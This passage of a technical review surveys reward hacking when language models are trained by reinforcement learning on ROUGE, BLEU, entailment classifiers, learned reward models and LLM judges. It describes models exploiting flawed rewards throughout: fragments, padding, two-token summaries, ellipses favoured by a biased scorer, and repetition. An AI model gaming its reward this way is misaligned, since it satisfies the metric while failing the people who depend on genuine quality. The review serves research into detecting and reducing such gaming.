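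They also confirmed that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare the two. The methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak than best-of-N.

The main weakness of the study is that it uses a gold model in place of human judgment. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer a small proxy ranked best of ten was "A sponge", which is correct, while the one it ranked best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole. The gold model also scored the pothole higher, at 0.55 against 0.48 for the sponge. The curves measure how far the proxy's rankings depart from the gold model's, so they leave out the gold model's own errors. The two kinds of model are also built alike and may share mistakes, in which case quality as judged by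 human readers could start to decline earlier than the curves show.

### Later tests and corrections

The correction to the KL formula affects the horizontal axis of Gao's best-of-N curve. Where short answers recur often, the true divergence is smaller than the plotted value, so part of the curve may be too far to the right. The gold scores at each N remain valid.

The most direct follow-up is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026). They used a 70B gold model and newer proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and applied best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples for each of 128 test prompts. They asked how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, used to train the proxy, a question Gao's team had not managed to answer cleanly.

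The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. By this formula, increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 adds slightly less than increasing them from 1,000 to 10,000. For the 0.6B proxy trained on error-free labels, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment clearly shows that returns diminish, but not exactly how fast.

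Aouad and colleagues also derived a limit on the gain from a simplified model, in which the qualities of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. With a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain cannot exceed

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum agrees with Gao's finding that quality at first rises in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. The second means that, past a certain divergence, the comparisons no longer contain enough information to support any further gain. A team should therefore allow more optimisation when it has more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount. The value of $p$ is unknown for real tasks, so the formula can't yet tell anyone when to stop.

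Other work suggests that quality can also rise and then fall without a separate reward model, and with more than one optimisation method. According to Aouad and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues found the same inverted U in 2024 with methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a theoretical result that quality inevitably improves and then declines for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-N. This result must depend on some assumption about the proxy, because a proxy that ranked every output correctly would never cause a decline.

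Nearly all of this later evidence relies on models to judge model output. Aouad's team used no human labels and trained no policies, and they name both as next steps. The 2020 experiment is still the most direct evidence here that people judge summaries to be worse once optimisation goes too far, and that this happens sooner when optimising for ROUGE.

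## Ways to reduce the gaming, and how each can fail

Summaries stopped improving when they were optimised too far, whether for ROUGE or for the reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human comparisons. Some researchers have responded by limiting what reinforcement learning can change, so that the model rarely or never produces bad text that scores well. Others have changed the reward so that such text no longer scores well.

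### Selecting whole sentences

The 2017 model could write fragments because it chose one word at a time. Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, applied reinforcement learning to the choice of sentences instead. An extractor network picks sentences from the article, and an abstractor network rewrites each one more concisely. They trained both networks by likelihood, then kept the abstractor fixed while reinforcement learning adjusted the extractor, still with ROUGE as the reward. Because the abstractor was fixed, the reward could no longer affect how the system formed its sentences.

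The extractor receives a reward for each sentence it picks. The first pick is rewritten and its reward is the ROUGE-L score of the rewritten version against the first sentence of the reference. The second is scored against the second sentence, and so on. Once the reference has no sentences left, further picks receive no reward. The extractor can also choose to stop, and the reward for stopping is the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary. Padding therefore brings much less reward than it does under a single F1 score for the whole text.

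Reinforcement learning raised the system's ROUGE-1 from 38.38 to 40.04 and its ROUGE-2 from 16.12 to 17.61. ROUGE-2 improved about twice as much in proportion, as one would expect if the gains came from better content in intact sentences. The reward-only model of 2017 showed the opposite pattern.

Three raters per article then compared the final system with the likelihood-trained pointer-generator of See and colleagues on 100 articles. They preferred the new system by 137 votes to 120 for relevance and by 133 to 128 for readability, and called the rest ties. Chen and Bansal report this as an improvement in both. But if each vote were a coin toss, a gap of about 16 votes in either direction would be unremarkable. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that readability improved, though they are better evidence that it did not collapse.

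This method protects little beyond the grammar of single sentences. The abstractor can still introduce a false statement when it rewrites a sentence, with little effect on the ROUGE score. Because the abstractor processes each sentence separately, it may also keep a "he" whose antecedent was in a sentence the extractor left out.

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization*, point out that sentences can also repeat one another even when each matches the reference well. They used the references to pick the article sentence that best matched each reference sentence, and the rewritten results scored 52.09 on ROUGE-1. Picking the best set of sentences as a whole raised the score to 55.51.

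They therefore rewarded each pick with the amount by which it raised the ROUGE-L of the summary so far. If the first sentence brings the score to 0.25 and the second brings it to 0.32, the second earns 0.07. A near-duplicate of the first sentence would add words but few matches, so it could earn a negative reward. In their best system, this raised ROUGE-1 only from 41.58 to 41.90. Three raters per article ranked summaries of 20 articles for readability, and the totals were 61 points for this system, 59 for Chen and Bansal's and 60 for one that copies sentences unchanged. The test was very small, but the rewritten sentences were not obviously worse than the journalists' own.

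Selecting sentences narrows the range of possible summaries. Each summary sentence comes from a single article sentence, so the system can't combine facts from different paragraphs in one sentence. In Chen and Bansal's summaries, 10% of word pairs did not occur in the article, compared with 47.5% in the reference summaries.

### Staying close to the starting model

The mixed objective and the KL penalty let the model write anything but discourage it from drifting away from fluent text. In the 2017 experiment, the mixed version got the best ratings. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, had much worse results when they trained a different summariser on a mixture of ROUGE-L and a likelihood loss. ROUGE-L rose from 37.44 to 41.60, but readability, which three English speakers rated on 50 articles, fell from 7.07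 to 2.14. Relevance fell slightly, from 5.82 to 5.48. The summaries often started reasonably and became meaningless as they went on.

The team does not report the weight of the likelihood loss for this model. If they used the same tiny weight as Paulus and colleagues, it worked for one model and failed for another. That is plausible, because the right weight depends on how large the two losses are for a particular model and dataset.

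A KL penalty also involves a trade-off. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found that, when the task was to continue a text in a positive tone, letting the policy move further from its starting point earned more reward but gave less natural text. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes several limits of such penalties. Staying close to the starting model preserves its faults as well as its fluency, and likelihood-trained models sometimes favour text that is too short or repetitive. The penalty also discourages good summaries that the starting model would rarely write. This matters most when there are few references to learn from and the starting model is poor.

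Someone also has to choose the strength of the penalty. The reward can't guide this choice, since it is usually highest with little or no penalty. Early stopping has the same problem, and the results of Gao and colleagues suggest that it has much the same effect as the penalty.

The reliable way to decide when to stop training is to have people rate summaries from several stages, which is expensive. A cheaper method is to track a score that isn't part of the reward. In Scialom and colleagues' ROUGE-L experiment, ROUGE-2 fell from 17.78 to 16.30, which would have been a useful warning. But in the 2017 experiment, ROUGE-2 rose while readability fell sharply, so this check would not have revealed the problem.

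### Adding terms to the reward

Another approach keeps ROUGE in the reward and adds terms for what it misses. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, added two such terms. The first is a version of ROUGE that weights words by their importance, since standard ROUGE weights them all equally. To estimate importance, they trained a classifier on passages in which people had marked the answers to questions.

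The second uses an entailment classifier, a model that estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The reward is the average estimated probability that each sentence of the summary follows from the reference. Very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, presumably because a sentence that contains little information is easy to support. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by the summary's length divided by the reference's length.

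This correction has no upper limit, so it could encourage overly long summaries. With a 50-word reference, a 50-word summary with an average probability of 0.8 earns 0.8, but a 100-word summary with an average of 0.5 earns 1.0. Repeating a well-supported sentence would also raise the reward, because the average stays high while the length grows. Pasunuru and Bansal do not report summaries like this. During training, they alternated between the entailment reward and the weighted ROUGE reward and kept a likelihood loss, and both practices would discourage padding.

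On 100 articles, raters preferred the team's summaries to the pointer-generator's by 55 to 34 for relevance and 54 to 33 for readability. These margins are unlikely to be due to chance, but the test doesn't show how much the new reward terms contributed, because nobody rated a version trained on ordinary ROUGE. According to the team's classifier, the average entailment probability was 27.2% for the likelihood-trained model, 28.2% after training on ROUGE and 29.0% after training on entailment. More than half of this small gain came with training on ROUGE alone, and the gain was measured with the same classifier that supplied the reward.

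*Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), from the same Salesforce group as the 2017 experiment, added a reward for new wording. It defined novelty as the share of a summary's distinct three-word sequences that do not occur in the article, multiplied by the ratio of summary length to reference length. The combined reward weighted ROUGE-L at 0.9 and novelty at 0.1. With the full model, the share of novel three-word sequences rose from 19.8% to 37.3%, while ROUGE-1 fell by about a third of a point.

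Raters gave the new summaries 6.35 out of 10 for readability, compared with 6.76 for the pointer-generator and 6.79 for another earlier model. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. One reason may be that mistakes create novel word sequences as easily as paraphrases do. In one published summary, a police officer "survived with a bullet wound a boston hospital". Leaving out a few words produced "bullet wound a" and "wound a boston", which the article is unlikely to contain. Two of the summary's three sentences also begin with "new:", which can add unfamiliar word sequences without adding much information. Both faults would have increased the novelty reward, although a single example isn't enough to establish that the reward caused either of them.

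Scialom and colleagues added question answering to the reward. A program answers fill-in-the-blank questions, like those of Hermann and colleagues, using only the summary. The reward depends on how closely its answers match the correct ones and how much probability it gives to the latter. The questions can come from the article itself, so this part of the reward needs no reference summary. On the summaries that people had rated for the 2017 experiment, the program's confidence had a correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L.

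The team then combined ROUGE-L with the two question-answering scores. The model trained with equal weights on the three scores got 5.94 for readability and 6.34 for relevance. The model trained with weights fitted to the 2017 ratings got 6.96 and 6.21. Both were clearly above the likelihood-trained model's 5.82 for relevance, but only the second was about as readable as that model.

The new reward may not explain the whole difference between 2.14 and 6.96 for readability. The question-answering versions gave equal weight to the likelihood loss and the reinforcement learning loss, which may have been far more likelihood training than the ROUGE version received. Comparing the two question-answering versions is safer because they used the same mixture of losses. ROUGE-L had a third of the total reward weight in the less readable version and just under a quarter in the other.

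### When one term dominates

The weights in a combined reward can be misleading, because a term's influence also depends on how much it varies between samples. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analysed this problem for GRPO, which first adds a sample's rewards together, then subtracts the average of its group and divides by the standard deviation. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the $i$-th has a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, its correlation with the resulting training signal is

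$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}},$$

where $K$ is the number of rewards. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first.

The team tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, using BLEURT to reward accuracy and a readability score to reward easy Japanese. A model based on Llama earned high readability scores by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually by not writing in Japanese at all. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

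| Llama-based model | BLEURT | Readability score | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The last column gives the judgements of another language model, GPT-4o-mini, where 50% means no preference. GRPO also lowered BLEURT for the two other models the team tried, but GPT-4o-mini still preferred the trained models' translations to those of the starting models 53% and 66% of the time.

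MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, so multiplying one reward by ten doesn't change the training signal. With $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with that signal, or 0.71 for two rewards.

The researchers did not test summarisation, but the same arithmetic applies to it. Kryściński and colleagues gave novelty a weight of 0.1, but its influence also depended on how much novelty and ROUGE-L varied between samples. Pasunuru and Bansal alternated between rewards to avoid choosing weights, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Each update still depends on the difference between the sampled and greedy summaries' scores, so a reward with larger differences has a stronger effect when it is used.

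Giving every term equal influence can also go wrong. Suppose all the samples for an article are accurate, and an entailment classifier gives them probabilities between 0.97 and 0.98. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation would make these meaningless differences count as much as real differences in content. Normalisation prevents one reward from dominating another by accident, but someone still has to decide how much each quality should matter.

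### Rewards without a reference summary

All these combinations except the question-answering scores still compare the output with a reference. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues instead trained a reward on human ratings, a year before Stiennon and colleagues published their larger study. They used existing ratings of 2,500 summaries, with five summaries for each of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles.

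Böhm and colleagues first checked how well ROUGE identified good summaries among the five. Every version of ROUGE they tried had a correlation below 0.31 with the ratings. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was among the two best for its article. Only about 40% of the summaries that ROUGE picked out as good met this standard. They argue that an evaluation metric should rank summaries across the whole range of quality, whereas a reward mainly has to separate the best from the mediocre.

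Their best reward model encodes the article and the summary with BERT and learns to predict which of two summaries people rated higher. Summarisers trained on this reward got higher human ratings than the leading likelihood-trained and ROUGE-trained systems.

The ratings covered summaries from the likelihood-trained and mixed models of Paulus and colleagues, but none from the model trained on ROUGE alone. The reward model therefore had few chances to learn that strings of fragments are bad. It might still give them low scores, but good results on the rated summaries do not guarantee this.

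In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an existing entailment classifier instead of ratings of summaries. Their reward was the classifier's log-probability that the whole summary follows from the article. They also used a KL penalty.

They mainly used XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary of the rest. The opening often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, and earlier researchers had found that only about 20% of the references follow from their articles. An overlap reward would therefore encourage a model to add unsupported details. The human evaluation covered 100 articles. Three raters judged each summary and answered "no" if it had even a slight fault.

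| Version | ROUGE-1 | Entailed (classifier) | Supported by article (raters) | Covers main points (raters) | Concise (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-trained | 45.32 | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Entailment reward, stronger penalty | 44.80 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, weaker penalty | 41.77 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| Reference summary | – | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

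The version with the lowest ROUGE score did best on every rating in the table, and raters found at least 98% of the summaries from both trained versions comprehensible. Removing unsupported references from the likelihood training data worked less well than reinforcement learning, raising the share of supported summaries to only 31.3%.

In this case, the version trained with a stronger penalty improved much less. The two versions also used different sampling settings, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the idea that a good reward can withstand more optimisation than a poor one, and that the right penalty strength depends on the reward.

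Two changes in the summaries suggest how this reward would fail. The average summary became 18% shorter, and the share of its words that also occur in the article rose from 69% to 75%. A summary is easier to support if it says less or copies more. The raters evidently didn't mind these changes at this stage, since they found the summaries both more informative and more concise.

There were also few errors left that the reward could correct. The classifier rejected only about 5% of the final summaries across the test set, but the raters found unsupported content in 43% of their sample. The raters were stricter, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, further training on this classifier would mostly increase its confidence in summaries it already accepts, including many that contain errors.

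### Loopholes in learned rewards

Pang and colleagues found an extreme case of the same incentive. They trained a model to summarise several articles while staying faithful to all of them. The reward came from a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy, and the shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. After reinforcement learning, over 90% of the model's summaries had two tokens or fewer. A near-empty summary makes no false claims, and the classifier's training data included none marked as bad.

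The researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the policy produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. They say a learned reward can also go wrong because of labelling errors or accidental patterns in the data. They demonstrated all three problems with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. The model received the first part of a valid grid as a sequence of digits and had to write the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely the completed grid was to be valid.

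To test the effect of labelling errors, they added 500 invalid grids that ended in 7 to a million training examples and marked them as valid. No other grid in the data ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted all 1,000 newly sampled invalid grids with this ending. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A likelihood-trained model, which learned from the same mislabelled examples, completed 74.7% of grids correctly.

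To test accidental patterns, the team labelled the data correctly but chose it so that nearly all the invalid grids had a repeated digit in their last nine. The classifier was 99.9% accurate. The trained model mostly learned to avoid such repeats, and 92.8% of its grids without a repeat there were still invalid. In the covariate shift test, every training grid ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but accepted 659 of 1,000 with other endings.

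Accidental patterns in training data caused similar trouble in Chinese-to-English translation. A model learned to judge each word by training on translations in which experts had marked the errors. In those translations, 98.3% of ellipses ("...") were free of errors. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations with an ellipsis rose above three-quarters. In another run, the favoured word was "conduct", and one translation said that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". Banning ellipses would probably not have helped for long, because another word with the same advantage could have replaced them.

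These experiments also show the limits of a KL penalty, because every run included one. The team also trained a German-to-English model with BLEURT as the reward. BLEURT's own training data included very few long or repetitive translations. The model's BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of long passages became increasingly repetitive, even with a strong penalty. On these passages, BLEURT gave slightly higher average scores to very repetitive translations than to ones with little repetition.

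Some loopholes are harder to recognise because the resulting text looks good. The summarisers in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* learned from human comparisons and became what the researchers call "smart copiers". Copying is a safe way to satisfy a labeller, since the sentences are grammatical and usually true to the article. It is debatable whether this counts as gaming. Readers of news summaries may be happy with well-chosen sentences from the article, as Stiennon's labellers were. But if the aim was a model that can condense and paraphrase, a high reward for copying does not show that it has learned to do so.

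Pang and colleagues think that collecting human judgments repeatedly is an effective remedy. People rate the policy's latest outputs, the reward model learns from the new ratings, and training continues. If the policy starts to write two-token summaries, they soon appear in the reward model's data with low ratings. This directly addresses covariate shift, but it requires new labels in every round. It also can't correct a bias that the labellers share, such as a preference for longer summaries.

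### Language models as judges

Another language model, prompted to act as a judge, is a cheaper source of judgments. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that such judges, reward models and evaluation metrics all assign a score to a text, but that researchers study them separately and repeat one another's mistakes. In his sample of papers, fewer than 10% of citations were between the fields.

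He also thinks that moving from n-gram overlap to metrics that compare meaning greatly reduced reward hacking, because models no longer gained from producing relevant words without fluent context. He cites the question-answering rewards of Scialom and colleagues as one example. But metrics that compare meaning can still have odd weaknesses. BERTScore, for example, gives a high score to a single full stop.

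Gehrmann tested current language-model judges on SEAHORSE, a large set of human judgments of summaries in several languages. Several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were used to classify whether the source article supported each of 7,793 summaries. Their answers matched the human answers 70% to 74% of the time, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.50. A smaller model trained specifically on SEAHORSE reached a correlation of 0.59. Gehrmann notes that other researchers have found that judges outperform specialised metrics in similar tests, so the question is still open, and newer models may do better.

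His translation experiment gives similarly mixed support for specialised metrics. A three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters beat GPT-4o at choosing the better of two translations from English into Chinese, with 86% accuracy against 80%. From Chinese into English, GPT-4o was more accurate, with 77% against 59%.

Accuracy figures like these only roughly predict how well a judge would work as a reward. The classifier that led to two-token summaries was 79% accurate, while the Sudoku classifier, which failed just as badly, was 99.3% accurate. Reinforcement learning exploits errors that favour a particular kind of text, so a judge with many scattered errors might be safer than one with a few consistent ones.

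Gehrmann's results give some reason to expect consistent errors. The two reasoning models in his test gave the same answer 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. He infers that the models respond to similar features of the text. If a team used one model as the reward and the other to evaluate the result, a summariser that had learned to exploit a shared error would probably score well with both.

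## N-gram rewards with present-day language models

Paulus and colleagues trained their 2017 summariser mainly on a few hundred thousand news articles. Present-day language models are first trained on vast amounts of general text, so they begin reinforcement learning with much better grammar and broader knowledge. Since 2025, several research groups have used BLEU or ROUGE to reward such models. One group found that BLEU worked about as well as a reward model trained on human preferences, and saw none of the broken text reported in 2017. Other groups had weaker results, especially with ROUGE.

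### How GRPO uses a score

Most of these groups use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often four or eight, and a program scores each one. If the scores are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean score of the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. As in self-critical training, all the tokens in an answer share the same credit or blame. Like PPO, GRPO limits the size of each update, and it usually includes a KL penalty.

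Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences in overlap matter more. Suppose four answers score 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43. Their mean is 0.415 and their standard deviation is 0.0112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four answers that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have the same advantages. Self-critical training uses the raw difference in scores, so its advantages would be ten times as large in the second case. If the answers and the reference each have 200 words, the best and worst answers in the first group differ by only six matching words under ROUGE-1.

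Scoring answers relative to one another helps with hard prompts, where every answer may have little overlap with the reference but the model still needs to learn which is best. It is risky when the answers are about equally good, because a quirk of the metric can decide which gets credit. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in image generation. When the scores within a group were close together, GRPO turned tiny gaps into large advantages, and the model learned to exploit irrelevant features. In one run, the reward kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated.

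### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

In *BLEUBERI* (2025), Chang, Kim and colleagues first checked whether BLEU scores match people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They used 889 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. The conversations had no reference answers, so the team had other language models write some.

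With five references per question, BLEU picked the preferred answer 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have been right 65.1% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%, and one with 27 billion reached 77.6%, although the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger model. With 889 conversations, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU was close to both reward models.

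Agreement depended on the source of the references. With a single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, it was above 72%. With one by a model of half a billion parameters, it fell to 60.9%, which is worse than choosing by length. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references gave only 69.5%, probably because they were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look quite different.

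These figures are far above the 57% that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE on summaries, but their test was harder. Their pairs came from a single model, whereas Chatbot Arena normally compares two different models, one of which may be much better than the other. The Chatbot Arena test also left out ties. GRPO compares answers from a single policy, so Stiennon and colleagues' test is closer to how a reward is used in training.

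For training, Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly for writing tasks, each with a reference answer. People wrote 45% of the references, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. For each starting model, the team kept the 5,000 prompts where its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained the model on these prompts in a single pass with GRPO, sampling eight answers of up to 512 tokens per prompt.

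The experiments compared BLEU as a reward with the 8B reward model, a random reward, and likelihood training on the same references. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, judged by another language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Llama did not handle chat-style prompts well enough at first, so it received likelihood training on all 50,000 prompts before these experiments.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
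|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Likelihood, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Likelihood, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU came close to the reward model on two of the three models. A fast implementation also computes BLEU about 48 times as quickly as the 8B reward model produces a score. The random reward brought almost no gain for the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse. The gains from BLEU are therefore unlikely to come only from sharpening, the explanation Choshen and colleagues had suspected for gains in translation.

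The comparison with likelihood training is less favourable to the BLEU reward. With as many update steps as GRPO, likelihood training beat BLEU on both Qwen models, by 1.2 and 3.9 points. The team points out that no comparison is entirely fair, because the two methods use such different updates. But the table does not show any gain from using good references to compute a reward instead of imitating them directly.

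Language-model judges can miss faults that people would notice, so two of the paper's co-authors also compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They had not set up the test and did not know which model had written each answer. In 120 pairs, one rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good 67.5% of the time, and the other did so 52.5% of the time.

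Those percentages include ties, so they look better than win rates would. The second annotator preferred the reward-model version in the remaining 57 pairs. If this person called more than six pairs ties, the BLEU-trained model lost more comparisons than it won. The annotators also agreed only moderately. The test is too small to show that the two models are equally good, but it is good evidence against a collapse like the one in 2017, because answers that trailed off into fragments would have lost nearly every comparison with fluent ones.

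The BLEU-trained model also did well on factual accuracy, measured by an automatic checker that split answers into claims and searched the web for evidence. On questions that need long factual answers, the model scored 89.0, against 87.0 for the reward-model version and 81.6 for one pass of likelihood training. On history questions, it scored 54.2, against 50.5 for the reward-model version and 51.4 for likelihood training. On a third set, the BLEU and reward-model versions were level. Individual answers could still be badly wrong. When asked about the oldest living person, the three versions gave three different birth dates for the same woman, and the checker rejected all of them.

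### Why the text did not break down

Much of the difference from 2017 may come from the task. Chang and colleagues trained models to follow instructions, not to summarise, and before this training the models often failed to follow them. When a prompt asked for headlines about renewable energy, the 7B starting model responded with a programming exercise about baskets of fruit and some Korean text. Almost any relevant answer would overlap more with the reference than a response like this, so the model can raise its score a lot just by doing what the prompt asks. The 2017 summariser already wrote passable summaries before reinforcement learning, so it had less room to raise its score by writing better ones.

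An experiment with easier prompts supports this explanation. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of 1,000 prompts, chosen by the BLEU scores of the starting model's answers. The benchmark average was 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones, 38.8 on medium ones and 33.4 on the easiest, slightly below the starting model's 34.3. BLEU was therefore a useful reward only when the model's answers did not already resemble the references. Stiennon and colleagues found something similar when ROUGE scores stopped matching labellers' judgements of which summaries were better. GRPO may add to the problem on easy prompts by magnifying the small differences that remain.

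A stronger starting model is another likely reason. If nearly all the sampled answers are grammatical, fragments rarely appear and training has few chances to reinforce them. All three starting models tested in the paper are modern, so its results can't show what BLEU would do to a weak one. The gain was 10.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.7 for the 3B version.

To test the effect of reference quality more directly, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same 1,000 hard prompts with references from different sources. The original references gave an average of 45.3, five references per prompt gave 44.2, and single references from o4-mini and Claude gave 42.9 and 42.4. Gemini's references gave 34.6, no real improvement on the starting model. Poor or unsuitable references can evidently remove the benefit of training on BLEU, but even the Gemini version did not score below the starting model.

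BLEU's own formula offers some protection, though not mainly through its brevity penalty. Suppose an answer has $c$ words, the reference has $r$, and $c$ is smaller than $r$. If the number of matches stays fixed, BLEU is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{e^{\,1-r/c}}{c},$$

which increases with $c$ until the answer is as long as the reference. Up to that point, even words that match nothing raise the score. With a 100-word reference, adding ten useless words to a 50-word answer raises BLEU by about 16%. This may be part of the trouble with Gemini's references, which averaged 670 tokens, while the model could write at most 512 in training.

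When an answer is longer than the reference, BLEU's brevity penalty does not apply, but precision discourages padding, as it did in the GLEU reward that Google used for translation. BLEU also counts matching runs of up to four words, and writing in fragments tends to break up those runs. Chang and colleagues found that neither the brevity penalty nor n-gram precision on its own agreed well with human judgements, but they did not train a model on either one alone.

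The remaining explanation is that training stopped before any damage appeared. The main runs had 1,250 update steps, and the team reports that it did not fully explore the effect of training time. Increasing the number of hard prompts from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the reward-model version's score from 44.1 to 45.9, while the BLEU version's fell from 45.3 to 44.6. The drop may be an early sign of damage, but it is too small to mean much. Finding out whether it continues would take human comparisons at increasing levels of optimisation, like those of Stiennon and colleagues.

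### "Certainly!" and "Sure!"

The BLEU-trained models did pick up one odd habit of opening answers with "Certainly!", which their starting models rarely did. The 7B Qwen model opened 27.1% of its answers this way, and the 3B model 51.6%.

Chang and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to be reward hacking, because "Certainly!" appears in fewer than 1% of the references and so would rarely earn a match. They think GRPO amplified a slight bias from Qwen's earlier training. The reward-model versions support this explanation, since they began 35.2% and 70.6% of their answers with "Sure!" even though their reward did not involve the references. The Llama models rarely used either opening. Because the habit appears under two unrelated rewards but mainly in Qwen, it probably comes from Qwen rather than the rewards.

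Under BLEU, an unmatched word can still help an answer that is shorter than its reference, so the low number of matches is not enough to settle the question. But the benefit is tiny, since two extra unmatched tokens raise BLEU by only about 0.2% for a 100-word answer and a 110-word reference.

The way GRPO assigns credit could also explain the habit. If a Qwen model that starts with "Certainly!" is more likely to answer the question instead of writing something unrelated, responses with that opening will score higher on average. GRPO then credits every token in them, including the opening, so the word would become more common even though it adds nothing to the score itself. The team could test this by making the starting model begin with "Certainly!" and measuring whether the rest of its answer improves.

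For the human comparison, the team removed the openings from the answers so that annotators could not recognise a model by its first word. This was sensible, but it means that the ratings do not reflect any annoyance the openings would cause readers.

### Weaker results with ROUGE

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, also used GRPO for general questions and instructions, but started with versions of Qwen that could already follow instructions. They compared ROUGE-L and BERTScore with two learned rewards. One was a standard reward model with 3 billion parameters, whose only inputs are the prompt and the answer. The other was their own PrefBERT, a model with 150 million parameters that compares an answer with a reference and predicts how people would rate it from 1 to 5.

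GPT-4 rated the results on the same scale. Four of the authors also rated answers to 150 prompts, 50 from each of three datasets, without knowing which model had written them. The paper's overall human ratings contain an error, since PrefBERT's overall figure of 3.36 is lower than its average on all three datasets. So the table also gives the plain mean of the three dataset averages.

| Reward for the 3B model | GPT-4 rating | Human rating (as published) | Human rating (mean of datasets) | Words per answer |
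|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 3.27 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.20 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 3.18 | 180 |
| 3B reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 258 |

The human evaluation figures conflict on whether ROUGE-L training helped or hurt the 3B model, but the difference is small either way. The main faults in the model's answers were vagueness and repetition, though the answers did not break into fragments. When asked to categorise several AI technologies, it gave a generic definition of each. The share of repeated word pairs rose from 4.7% to 8.6%. The 1.5B model did much worse, with GPT-4's average rating of its answers falling from 3.21 to 2.62 after ROUGE-L training. This fits the idea that a strong starting model protects against damage.

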